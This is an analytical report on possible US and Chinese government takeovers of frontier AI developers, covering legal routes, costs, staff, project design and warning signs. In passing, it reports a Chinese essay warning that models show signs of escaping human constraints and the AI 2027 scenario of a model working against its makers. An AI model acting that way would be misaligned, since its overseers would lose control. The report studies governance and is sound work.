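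Other facts that look suspicious fit both readings. The weapons laboratories would need strict security for any AI project because they handle nuclear secrets. Three of the challenges on the White House list involve nuclear materials or weapon parts, which is ordinary work for the department. Presidents have also compared many programs with the Manhattan Project, so the comparison is weak evidence for either reading.

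Officials in a hurry to train a frontier model would not wait for Solstice, which is another reason to doubt that Genesis is the beginning of a takeover. They could try to use the Defense Production Act to get computing power from cloud companies, or work with a developer in its own data centers. The laboratories would then be more useful for their security and legal status than for their chips.

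The evidence favors reading Genesis in 2026 as a research program, though what the Department of Energy is building could later be used for a government-run AGI project. That possibility shouldn't be dismissed altogether, because the early atomic program also began with small grants to scientists and grew through reorganizations. But many research programs begin this way and remain research programs.

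### Changes that would settle the question

One change that looks important is only a change of name. The department now calls Lux a "Super Intelligence" supercomputer, but since the administration uses that term for all AI, it tells readers nothing about whether the laboratories are pursuing AGI. Changes in what the laboratories do would be much better evidence:

- **An AGI goal in the mandate.** The order tells the energy secretary to update the list of challenges every year, so the administration could add a general-purpose AI system without asking Congress. A goal of building a model that matches human experts across most fields would be strong evidence, especially if it came with its own budget. Another model for proteins or power grids would be no evidence at all.
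- **Frontier-scale training runs.** A single team would need most of a large machine for weeks or months. Other scientists would lose their computing time and would probably complain, which makes such a run fairly hard to hide on a shared system like Lux. It would be easier to hide on a machine built for one purpose. The evidence would be stronger if government officials had chosen the model, since a company can also rent a laboratory computer for its own work.
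- **Exclusive or classified use.** Lux operates at a moderate security level that permits export-controlled data, and Oak Ridge plans to add support for some military technical data and health records. If the department closed Lux or Solstice to outside customers and moved it to a classified network, most of the present science teams would have to leave. A new classified computer at Livermore would reveal much less, because weapons designers already use such machines.
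- **Company staff and weights at laboratory sites.** A copy of a model is not enough. In January 2025, before the Genesis Mission existed, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at the three weapons laboratories. It kept its own copy and went on developing new models elsewhere. The balance would change if a developer had to keep its newest weights only at a government site, or if its researchers moved there to train the next model under the department's direction.

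The last two changes together would be the hardest to explain as ordinary science. A laboratory might put a commercial model on a classified computer to design weapon parts, but that work would not give it a reason to bring in the developer's training team and stop the company from working on the model anywhere else.

The energy secretary's annual report to the president could give an earlier warning, because Trump's order calls for it to list any new legal authority the mission needs. A request for power to assign researchers, take custody of model weights or direct the use of private computing would suggest that the department no longer expected voluntary partnerships to be enough. The order does not require the department to publish the report, so such a request might first become public in a budget proposal or a bill.

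## What would a full takeover need that partial measures do not supply?

A state that wanted to run frontier development would need legal authority over the developers, a lot of money, people who know how to train the models, computing power and secure sites. The measures of 2025 and 2026 temporarily supplied some of these. Export controls kept two Anthropic models off the market for 19 days, and a rated order under the Defense Production Act could divert chips for as long as Congress keeps the Act in force. Neither measure gives officials lasting power to decide what a developer trains next, or a way to keep the researchers who would train it. Most ways of getting either would leave public evidence.

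### Buying, seizing and commanding a developer

The government could buy a developer, seize it, or leave it with its owners and tell it what to do. A purchase needs willing sellers and money from Congress. A seizure relies on eminent domain, the power to take property without the owner's consent, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023) describes as older than the Constitution. A president would also need a statute authorizing the seizure, since the Supreme Court ruled against Truman when he seized the steel mills without one.

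The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment would then require the government to pay "just compensation" for any private property it takes for public use. This is normally the fair market value, or what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The clause also protects intangible property and contract rights, according to Justia's *Just Compensation*, so it would cover a developer's shares and its agreements with cloud providers. It probably covers model weights too. In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) explains that weights lack the human author that copyright requires, but that developers can protect them as trade secrets, which the Supreme Court recognized as private property in 1984.

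Calling a seizure a tax might not free the government from having to compensate the owners. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, argues that taking half of a company's stock is confiscation whatever Congress calls it. The post concedes that the line between a tax and a taking can be fuzzy, and courts have rarely treated a federal tax as a taking, so the outcome is less certain than the title suggests. The post also opposes the Trump administration's method of gaining stakes through pressure and subsidies, but finds it less obviously unconstitutional.

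The government would owe compensation for a seizure even if it left the managers in place. When it seized coal mines during World War II, it had mine officials run them as its agents, flew an American flag at every mine, and put up placards reading "United States Property!" In 1951 the Supreme Court held that this was a real taking. The usual payment for temporary possession of a business is the reasonable value of its use, according to the opinion in *Pewee Coal*, which FindLaw reproduces. In a 1949 case about a laundry that the Army took over during the war, the Court ruled that the government had to pay for the temporary use of the laundry's delivery routes as well as its building, according to the official U.S. Reports. A developer whose subscribers left for rivals during a year of government operation could make a similar claim.

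Commanding a company is cheaper, because regulation becomes a taking only when it goes too far. The usual test comes from a 1978 case in which New York City refused to let the Penn Central railroad company build an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. The Supreme Court ruled for the city after weighing three factors:

- how much value the owner lost
- how far the rule upset expectations on which the owner had reasonably invested
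- the character of the government's action, meaning roughly whether it resembled a seizure or ordinary regulation

Musser calls the meaning of the last factor "often mysterious". A rule that destroys all of a property's economic value is a taking, and courts don't need to weigh the factors, but judges disagree about whether this applies to property other than land.

Suppose Lakeside AI is worth $400 billion. Congress requires official approval for each training run and moves Lakeside's weights to a government facility, and the company's value falls to $160 billion. That 60% loss would not guarantee compensation, because the *Penn Central* opinion cited older cases in which landowners lost 75% or more and received none. Investors who bought shares after June 2026 would also struggle to say that they never expected the government to intervene. Lakeside's best argument is about the character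 of the government's action, because holding the weights and choosing the next model look much more like possession than like zoning.

Nobody can confidently predict the outcome of a compensation case. *TakeTok*, an article in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, found little case law on whether the government owes compensation for national-security bans or forced sales, partly because companies had challenged export bans on other constitutional grounds.

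Musser notes that the government can also sometimes take property in an emergency without paying. In 1952, for example, the Supreme Court denied compensation to oil companies whose Manila depots the US Army had destroyed to keep them from the Japanese. But the government had to pay for the mines and the laundry, which it used. By that logic, it might owe nothing if it deleted a model it judged dangerous, but a great deal if it kept the model and used it.

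| Route | What the government needs | What the owners get | Public trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | Willing sellers and money from Congress | The agreed price | An appropriation, a shareholder vote, securities filings |
| Seizing | A statute | Fair market value, or the value of the use if the seizure is temporary | A proclamation or court order, then disputes over the price |
| Commanding | A statute, an order or a contract | Payment for the work, and often nothing for lost independence | A bill, a contract notice or a takings lawsuit, but possibly nothing if the company gives in |

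### What two developers would cost

In November 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Anthropic ended its first day on the stock market, November 19, worth roughly $1.75 trillion (ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026)). Compensating the owners of both would cost about:

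$1.25 trillion + $1.75 trillion = $3 trillion

Buying the two companies would cost about three times the US defense budget for the 2026 fiscal year, which was roughly $1 trillion. The exact price would depend on the date a court chose for valuing them. Anthropic, for example, was worth $2.01 trillion shortly before noon on its first day of trading and lost $260 billion of that value in the afternoon.

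The full price overstates the burden because the government would own the companies in return. It could keep any profits and sell the shares later, as it did with General Motors. If it borrowed the $3 trillion at 4%, it would pay $120 billion a year in interest. But much of the price would reflect the companies' business with ordinary customers, and a project devoted to AGI might neglect or drop those customers. If it did, two of the world's most valuable businesses would lose a large part of their value.

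Contracts avoid most of this. Suppose the government instead paid each of the two companies $50 billion a year (an invented figure) to train models to its specification. The total would be $100 billion a year, which would take 30 years to reach $3 trillion. The annual payments wouldn't be much less than the interest on a purchase, but they would pay for work, whereas an owner would have to cover the running costs on top of the interest. The shareholders would also keep the risk that the companies turn out to be worth much less.

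Because a company can decline to renew a contract, a government can use money alone to obtain a project it runs, but not full state control. To get both, it would need to combine contracts with a legal power to compel companies.

A market crash would make it much cheaper for a government to buy AI companies. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose that the government take over both companies if investors decide they will never make enough money. They would turn the research teams into something like national laboratories and run the data centers like electricity or water utilities. They argue that frontier AI is a glaring gap in the $200 billion research portfolio Congress already oversees, and that public models could put democratic values ahead of shareholders' interests.

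They published this in August. Three months later Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest stock-market debut ever, so their condition is far from being met. Their proposal still shows why a high takeover price offers poor long-term protection, because the price falls as a developer weakens and is lowest when the developer most needs help. Officials might even lower the price themselves by threatening the company. Courts normally disregard a fall in value that the taking itself caused, but the owners would have to show how much of the fall came from the taking rather than from investors' ordinary doubts about AI.

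### Whether the staff would stay

A government can take custody of weights and chips, but it can't easily make researchers stay, let alone work hard. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by the blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer, argues that this could make a takeover self-defeating. No reliable recipe exists for a frontier model. Training runs succeed or disappoint for reasons the staff cannot fully explain, and much of the skill is judgment that nobody has written down. The people who have it can leave easily, because California does not enforce agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor, and many are already rich enough not to need the job.

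The damage in jhallard's scenario builds up slowly. Officials force a developer to retrain its model against the staff's wishes. Employees stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, their teams reorganize, and the next model is late. Investors lose confidence, and the company needs a government rescue, which brings board seats and security clearances that slow the company further. Customers notice the slower progress and gradually leave. The government ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier.

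As evidence, jhallard cites Meta, which hired top researchers from its rivals with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars but had not regained a place among the leaders by early 2026. That is a single case, and Meta may have had other problems. The scenario also assumes that the government pressures one developer while others can hire its staff. If it took control of all of them at once, researchers who wanted to stay in frontier AI would have to go abroad or start again. Many might also stay willingly in a war or after an AI disaster, as DuPont's reluctant managers did when they joined the Manhattan Project.

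Pay need not be an obstacle. If the government kept 200 crucial researchers at $10 million a year each, the cost would be:

200 × $10 million = $2 billion a year

That is less than 0.1% of the price of the two companies. The difficulty is political. Schneier and Sanders would bring salaries into line with the civil service and let anyone unhappy leave. By jhallard's account, that would give the lead in AI to whoever hired them. Employing the researchers through a contractor, as the national laboratories do, would avoid civil-service pay scales.

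The strongest reply to jhallard's argument is in the same post. AI now writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research, so each developer depends less on its staff. jhallard suggests that a developer relying on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, but one in which 15 executives oversee automated research looks more like a defense contractor, which governments have long experience of managing. Governments could therefore get control by waiting, which jhallard calls "nationalization by patience".

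Automation has probably weakened, but not removed, the protection that staff provide against a takeover. People still have to decide which experiments are worth running and notice when the results are wrong, and jhallard thinks the last 50 people in the building might keep their leverage indefinitely. Automation also makes a clumsy takeover more damaging, because if research moves twice as fast, six months of confusion loses a developer what used to be a year's progress. The need for staff is therefore a good reason to expect officials to act gently, but a weaker reason to expect them not to intervene.

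A project that needed these people would visibly affect their careers. Developers might offer unusual retention bonuses or ask hundreds of researchers to apply for security clearances. Many staff are on visas, so officials might create a fast immigration route for companies that cooperate, or exempt those companies from clearance rules. Barnett and Scher suggest that governments looking for secret AI projects abroad should track whether experts have disappeared from public life or stopped publishing, and the same method would work on American experts. One researcher's silence means little in such a secretive industry, but if senior people at several developers went quiet in the same few months, that would be harder to explain.

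### What a central project would contain

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most detailed public design for a state AGI project. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should or will create one. She assumes the government has already put AGI development into a single project under its direct control, and asks how to make that less dangerous.

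At the top is a civilian board of technical experts. Congress would give it legal power to approve or forbid each training run that uses computing power on a new scale, and each important use of a new model inside the project. The team would need the votes of a supermajority of the board at four points:

1. before the main training run starts
2. after that run, before further training that shapes the model's behavior
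3. before anyone uses the model inside the project, for instance to speed up research
4. before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

Each time, the team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe in a particular setting. Even junior staff could halt a training run at once, but they might have to justify it within an hour, and a longer pause would need more senior approval. The president could also stop all training, but the order would have to go through a designated person inside the project because the data centers would be air-gapped, or physically cut off from outside networks.

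The project would also have auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, to check whether it followed its own rules, and a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. An intelligence office would follow China's progress and plan for crises such as the theft of weights or an attempted coup by insiders. A team at a national laboratory, possibly Sandia, would develop ways to verify an international treaty limiting AI. This team could work outside the most secret part of the project, because verification methods are less sensitive than powerful models and the team could develop them separately.

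Several of these features would be easy to see. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modeling appointments to the board on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with no more than three of the five from one party. That would require a public law and confirmation hearings. If the Pentagon hired contractors to do the work, its ordinary inspector general would report to Congress twice a year and publish the nonsensitive parts.

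But a hurried government would leave out the most visible features, since the project could train models without a board, auditors or a treaty team. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so following her rules would delay AGI. A government that took over to slow development might accept that delay, but one that took over to beat China might not. The absence of a bill creating a board would therefore not be evidence against a project meant to beat China.

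A full takeover would need chips and guarded buildings. The national laboratories don't yet have enough chips, so an early project would probably use the developers' own data centers or those of their cloud providers. An air-gapped site can't serve the public, but if officials took only the sites used for training, customers would keep their chatbots and might notice nothing until the next model failed to appear. Utilities, chip suppliers and local officials would know sooner. Barnett and Scher list monitoring a nearby power grid as a possible way to detect a training run, but they present it as a research question, not a proven method.

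### Why these needs change the form of a takeover

A full takeover would cost trillions of dollars, require a statute that Congress has shown little interest in passing, and frighten the people who make the companies valuable. These obstacles make outright ownership unlikely in ordinary times.

The obstacles to a full takeover do much less to prevent government control. Under the cheapest arrangement, the company's shares would go on trading and its researchers would keep their employer and their pay. The work would continue in the company's data centers, now under guard. The government would pay by contract and could legally overrule the company on training, access and release. The owners might have a takings claim, but probably a weak one if the contracts were generous. The Cairo Review likewise describes formal seizure as "only the outer edge of a broader continuum".

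A full takeover needs the power to overrule developers, and the government does not clearly have it. The Defense Production Act is temporary and may not cover retraining, and export controls cannot make anyone build a model. A president could try to stretch these powers in an emergency, but a lasting project would be much safer with a new law, because developers worth trillions of dollars could afford to fight a project that lacked one.

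### What secrecy or an emergency could hide

| Need | Public trace | Could classification hide it? | Could an emergency compress it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A bill, proclamation or lawsuit | Not a statute's main text, but a secret order or legal opinion, yes | Yes, to days |
| Money | An appropriation or a securities filing | Partly, though hardly at $100 billion a year | Yes, because payment can follow the takeover |
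| People | Departures, clearances, silence | Partly | Only by waiving clearances |
| Computing power | Canceled cloud contracts, late models | For a while | Yes, if the chips are already running |
| Secure sites | Guards, building permits, power use | The purpose, but not the building | Only at existing sites |

A government can keep orders secret more easily than large sums of money. Congress can fund secret programs through classified parts of the budget, but the government publishes its total intelligence spending each year, which is a little over $100 billion. A secret program costing another $100 billion would almost double that total. To hide it, officials would have to spread the money across other agencies or pay the developers in something besides cash, such as chips or electricity.

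Because Anthropic is listed on the stock market, it must report a change of control within days, which makes one harder to hide. OpenAI is still private and has no such duty. But even a listed company is not allowed to put classified information in its filings, so its investors could learn of an event but not its details.

An emergency could remove nearly all the warning. Wilson gave the railroads two days' notice, and Congress agreed on their compensation three months later. Anthropic had to switch off its models as soon as the export-control letter arrived. Even a new statute can pass quickly. Congress voted to authorize military force three days after the September 11, 2001 attacks. In an emergency, the bill, the order and the first guards at a data center might all appear in the same week, and the money might come later.

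Researchers' decisions are harder to rush. Security clearances normally take months, and a government that could not wait would have to waive them or send home the foreign staff the developers rely on. Either choice would affect hundreds of people who can resign and who have friends at every other developer.

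## Would the same signs show up in China?

American law would create many of the public traces of a US takeover. A president needs a statute to seize a company, the owners can sue, and a listed developer has to disclose a change of control. Chinese officials face much weaker limits. They can call in a company's executives and give them unpublished instructions, and the company would have little chance of getting a court to overturn a decision that Communist Party leaders supported.

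Someone looking in China for the signs expected in the United States could therefore mistake routine administration for a takeover, or miss a real takeover, which might produce no bill, lawsuit or shareholder vote.

The updating rule for signposts shows how large the first mistake can be. In the earlier example, a sign that seldom appeared without a takeover raised the probability of one from 5% to about 44%. An order allocating AI chips might be that rare in the United States. Suppose Chinese officials allocate chips in 95% of takeovers but also in 80% of other cases (these figures are invented too). Then:

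new odds = (5 ÷ 95) × (95 ÷ 80) = 0.0625

That is a probability of about 5.9%, so the same act hardly changes the estimate.

### The tools Beijing already has

**Model registration.** Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot chatbot to everyone at the end of that month, after getting approval. The Chinese government has had formal authority over chatbot releases for years, while the US government improvised its own in June 2026. China's rules exempt models that companies only develop or use internally, so they give officials no formal say over training.

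**Small shareholdings with special rights.** In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance owns TikTok and makes the chatbot Doubao. State money in an AI company is weak evidence by itself, because ordinary state investment is also common, as Chen (2026) describes in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*.

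Chinese companies have to let Communist Party members organize at work, and ByteDance has a party committee. In 2018, after regulators closed one of ByteDance's apps over vulgar content, the company's founder publicly promised to strengthen the party's role there. No public case shows a party committee telling a developer which model to train, but the committees don't publish their minutes.

**Computing by state-owned enterprises.** The agency that supervises China's largest state companies is pushing them to build more computing capacity and support open-source AI, according to the Cairo Review. China Telecom, one of those companies, has trained large language models on Chinese-made chips since 2024. A federal agency training a large general-purpose model would be startling in the United States, but China Telecom's models attracted little attention.

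**Procurement.** The current five-year plan provides for government purchases of computing services. Local governments also use models from private companies. In February 2025, Shenzhen's Futian district began using assistants built on DeepSeek's models for official paperwork. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so an agency or army unit can run them without signing a contract with the company. Purchase records therefore understate how much the state uses these models.

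Beijing decides which foreign chips Chinese companies may buy. Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* cites two people as saying that Beijing has signaled it could let some companies buy a new Nvidia chip. These decisions affect how much computing power each developer has, but Beijing can approve a purchase without directing what the company trains on the chips.

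### The case for steering

An article in the Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little reason to seize its AI developers because it can already steer them. Officials can build the data centers, write the standards and organize the consortia while the companies stay formally independent, an arrangement the article calls a "strategic exoskeleton". It also cites a 2025 law that reaffirmed private companies' place in the Chinese economy.

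A seizure could also do the kind of damage that jhallard expects from an American one. Chinese developers depend on elite engineers, open research networks, commercial customers and the freedom to try new designs. A state-owned laboratory that lost these could fall behind even with privileged access to chips.

Two earlier episodes support parts of this argument. In November 2020, financial regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the payments company of Alibaba's founder Jack Ma, days after he criticized them. Ma later gave up control of Ant without the state having to expropriate it. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia's chips to train its next model, so even this mild direction seems to have delayed the company.

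### What the state got from DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a good test of the argument because it took no outside money until 2026. Its first funding round, completed in June, raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in 20 billion yuan himself. Other investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, as The Business Times reported in *China’s DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026). They got no voting rights in DeepSeek and could not sell for five years.

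The one exception was a state investor, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. It bought 1 billion yuan of DeepSeek shares directly, with voting rights and no ban on selling, according to 陈's *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (2026). Tencent invested ten times as much but got no voting rights and was subject to a ban on selling. The company registry lists the fund's stake as 0.28%, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026).

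The fund's special treatment gives the state a vote inside the company, which is evidence that the state isn't steering it only from outside. But the fund has only 0.28% of the votes, too few to outvote a founder whose beneficial stake was reportedly 84.29%. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) suggests that the fund can vote only on matters of computing power, and cautions that nobody had officially confirmed the terms. No published document shows that the fund has a veto.

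A second round of nearly $16 billion followed in the autumn, with some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions taking part, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The investors again entered through a partnership, according to registry data reported by 杨 (2026) in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*. China Mobile holds 7.65% of the partnership, a fund linked to the state insurer China Life holds 4.78%, and China Telecom holds 2.87%, for a total of 15.3%.

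Those are shares of the partnership, and their share of DeepSeek is much smaller. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.45 million to 19.92 million yuan. If all the new shares went to the partnership, it owns:

(19.92 − 16.45) ÷ 19.92 ≈ 17.4% of DeepSeek

The three state investors then indirectly own:

15.3% × 17.4% ≈ 2.7%

Other state-linked investors, such as the brokerage CITIC Securities, would raise the total somewhat. None of the state-linked investors has control, because Liang owns 99% of the company that manages the partnership. Most investors who asked for better terms were told the terms were not negotiable, and one state investor stayed out because it would not accept the structure. If the government had decided to run DeepSeek, it probably would not let its own phone companies invest on those terms.

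### Control over people

Beijing has been much stricter with the researchers. Since early 2026, leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have needed official approval to travel abroad. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives. China had previously restricted travel mainly for university researchers, nuclear scientists and staff of state-owned companies, according to *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026). New rules that took effect in September also allow exit bans on people officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (AFP, 2026).

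These restrictions weaken the argument that a seizure would drive away talent. If the best engineers need permission to leave, the state risks less by taking over their employer. But those engineers could still resign or do the minimum. Younger researchers could also emigrate before they become important enough for anyone to stop them, a possibility the Ukrainian site InternetUA mentions in its summary of the Bloomberg report.

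The travel rules are probably the best evidence in 2026 that Beijing treats private AI developers as national assets. They are weaker evidence that it plans to run them, because a government that only wanted to keep its technology at home would also have reason to restrict travel. Losing technology was the more immediate worry for officials. Meta had bought the Chinese-founded AI company Manus for $2 billion, and Beijing made it undo the deal.

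### Five conditions for harder measures

The Cairo Review lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider going further. An outsider could observe some of them much more easily than others.

| Condition | What an outsider could observe | Public evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A developer or model becomes indispensable while the company resists guidance, especially on military or security uses | A founder vanishing from public life, a blocked listing, a sudden change of managers | No known refusal by a leading developer |
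| A major safety or political incident, such as a serious cyberattack or unrest that regulators cannot contain | A service going offline, app-store removals, emergency rules | Smaller incidents, but no known disaster |
| War, an acute crisis over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten the supply of computing power | Military movements, new export rules, chip shortages | Sanctions tightening, no war |
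| American or allied developers cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on private companies with other priorities | US model releases and restrictions, though not how Beijing judges its own companies | A growing American lead |
| The state loses control over computing, for example through clusters abroad or foreign owners | Overseas data-center contracts, foreign share purchases, canceled deals | The Manus sale, which Beijing reversed |

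The third condition came closer to being met in November. Chinese developers had kept up partly by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting chips in other countries and training on the outputs of American models. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Washington and the American developers acted against all three that month, and puts the American lead at nine months, up from between three and six. Investors expected Chinese developers to turn to domestic chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026).

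If developers have to wait for scarce Huawei chips, the government can gain more say over training by influencing who gets them first, without issuing a new order.

The fourth condition, which the Cairo Review describes as perhaps the most important, depends largely on what happens in the United States. A US takeover of a frontier developer would also be a sign that China might do the same, since Beijing might conclude that Washington had seen something dangerous.

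Even then, according to the article, Beijing would probably start with measures short of expropriation, such as tighter licensing, compulsory government access to models, partnerships with state companies and direct instructions to managers. Most of these could stay secret, but customers abroad would immediately notice limits on foreigners' access to Chinese models.

The most useful sign to watch may be whether Chinese companies keep publishing their model weights. The Chinese commentator Zhou Li (2026) notes that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 all have public weights. A state that regarded these models as military secrets would not let its rivals download them. One company withholding its next model's weights would be weak evidence, because selling access is more profitable than giving models away. If all three stopped publishing in the same month, a government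 order would be a much more likely explanation.

### Official warnings about losing control

Chinese officials have become more open about the dangers of advanced AI. On November 3 the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), the government had already released a safety framework warning that AI development may accelerate itself.

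On November 16, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further in an essay signed Qing Yuan. The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. A column on the journal's website repeated the passage on November 27. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*.

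This is good evidence that people close to the leadership take loss of control seriously, but almost none about a takeover. The essay recommends laws, technical monitoring, early warning, emergency response and international cooperation that starts with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief. It also recommends that governments leave companies room to experiment, and it does not mention taking over developers. The US Senate bill S. 2938, by contrast, names nationalization as an option.

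The essay may also express the journal's view more than a change of policy, and jacquesthibs notes that it does not call for slowing down. A government that feared losing control could publish the same warning whether it planned to seize the developers, regulate them more strictly or negotiate with Washington. The text of the promised AI law will be much better evidence. A power to approve training runs or take custody of weights would be a far stronger sign than a general duty to keep AI safe.

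### How each side could misread the other

According to the Cairo Review, the greatest danger is that each government will mistake the other's partial controls for a military project. Chinese analysts have interpreted the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, and the company's engineers working inside the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let a private company's values limit its use of AI. American analysts often treat the Chinese government's steering of AI developers as proof that it has effectively nationalized them.

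Zhou Li cites the proposed 5% shareholdings and the reported use of generative AI to select targets in Iran as signs that the United States is tightening national control over a security tool. But he also notes that the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which he takes as evidence of deep contradictions inside the US government. Both readings have some basis, but internal contradictions describe US policy better than a single coordinated plan does.

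The way Americans talk about AI makes the darker interpretation easier to believe. A congressional commission and the president have both referred to the Manhattan Project, and the heads of AI companies have compared their technology to nuclear weapons. American readers know that such comparisons often lead to no action, but an intelligence officer in Beijing, who assumes that the companies and the government already work together, might take them as statements of intent.

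The American and Chinese governments could each tighten control over AI development while believing that they were only responding to the other. Suppose the NSA keeps a new American model to itself for three months, officially so that defenders can fix software flaws. Beijing cannot check whether the agency is also using the model to attack Chinese networks, so it orders its own developers to give the security services early access. Washington learns of the order, concludes that China has begun a military AI project, and moves American model weights to guarded sites. Beijing takes the move as confirmation of its original fear.

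The open-weight models that Chinese companies release are some evidence against such a spiral, and so is Beijing's restrained response when Trump renamed AI "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it respected the choice, as CNA reported in *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The ministry did not treat the new name as the announcement of a superintelligence program.

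Direct talks could reduce the danger, but Trump has been inconsistent about them. In September he rejected working with China on AI because the United States was ahead, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). On November 20, a day after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's short published account of the meeting added little. To prevent the misreading in the NSA example, the two governments would also have to tell each other when they hold back a model and why, which their intelligence agencies would probably resist.

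## Which moves would come first, and how much does each one tell us?

An analyst in Beijing trying not to mistake American regulation for a military project would need to know which steps toward state control are likely to come early, and which of those a government might also take for ordinary reasons. No government has openly taken over a frontier developer, so the only evidence about the likely order is forecasts. Two published forecasts are detailed enough to compare.

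### Two published sequences

The Cairo Review expects the US government to move in three stages, and to consider seizing a company only if those stages fail or a crisis interrupts them. In the first stage, visibility, officials find out what developers are doing through compulsory reporting, model tests and disclosure of large chip clusters. In the second, conditional permission, officials get a say over some training runs and releases and over who may use the riskiest models. In the third, operational integration, developers do part of their work in secret for security agencies, and officials direct some of the developers' computing capacity.

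*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, an invented company that leads the field. It is based partly on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants role-play decision-makers in a crisis. In late 2026 the Pentagon quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain. The following February the company shows officials a model that is almost as good at hacking as the best humans. A White House staffer sends the president a memo with options up to full nationalization, but the president holds off because his advisers think nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs".

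Chinese spies then steal the model's weights, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. In May OpenBrain's contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on its models. In August officials draw up a plan to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to give rival companies' data centers to OpenBrain. In October a whistleblower reveals that the newest model may be working against its makers, and the government joins the company's management through an "Oversight Committee".

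In the more cautious of the story's two endings, the president uses the DPA in November 2027 to shut down the AGI projects of five rival companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this a form of soft nationalization. They think it would be possible only because the rivals' leaders get a place in the combined project and agree not to sue.

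| Step | In the three-stage model | In the OpenBrain story | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials test models early | Visibility | February 2027 | Yes, mostly by agreement |
| Officials restrict a release | Conditional permission | Not needed | Yes, in June 2026 |
| The military relies on a developer's models | Operational integration | From late 2026 | Partly |
| Researchers need security clearances | Expected eventually | May 2027 | No known company-wide rule |
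| Officials decide which developer gets chips | Operational integration | Planned in August 2027, done in November in one ending | No |
| Officials help to manage the company | Not listed | October 2027 | No |
| The state owns the company | Last resort | Considered and put off in February 2027 | No |

In both sequences, officials start by getting access to models, rely heavily on contracts and existing powers, and can postpone taking ownership. The sequences differ mainly on releases. OpenBrain keeps its best models inside the company, so officials never have to block a launch, whereas the Cairo Review treats the authority to release a model as the main thing governments and developers will fight over.

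Events so far have not followed either order closely. Anthropic signed its Pentagon contract in the summer of 2025, almost a year before officials made it withdraw two models, so some operational integration came before conditional permission. The government also reversed a step toward visibility in January 2025, when President Trump canceled the 2023 reporting rule. The stages are more useful as a list of decisions to watch than as a fixed sequence.

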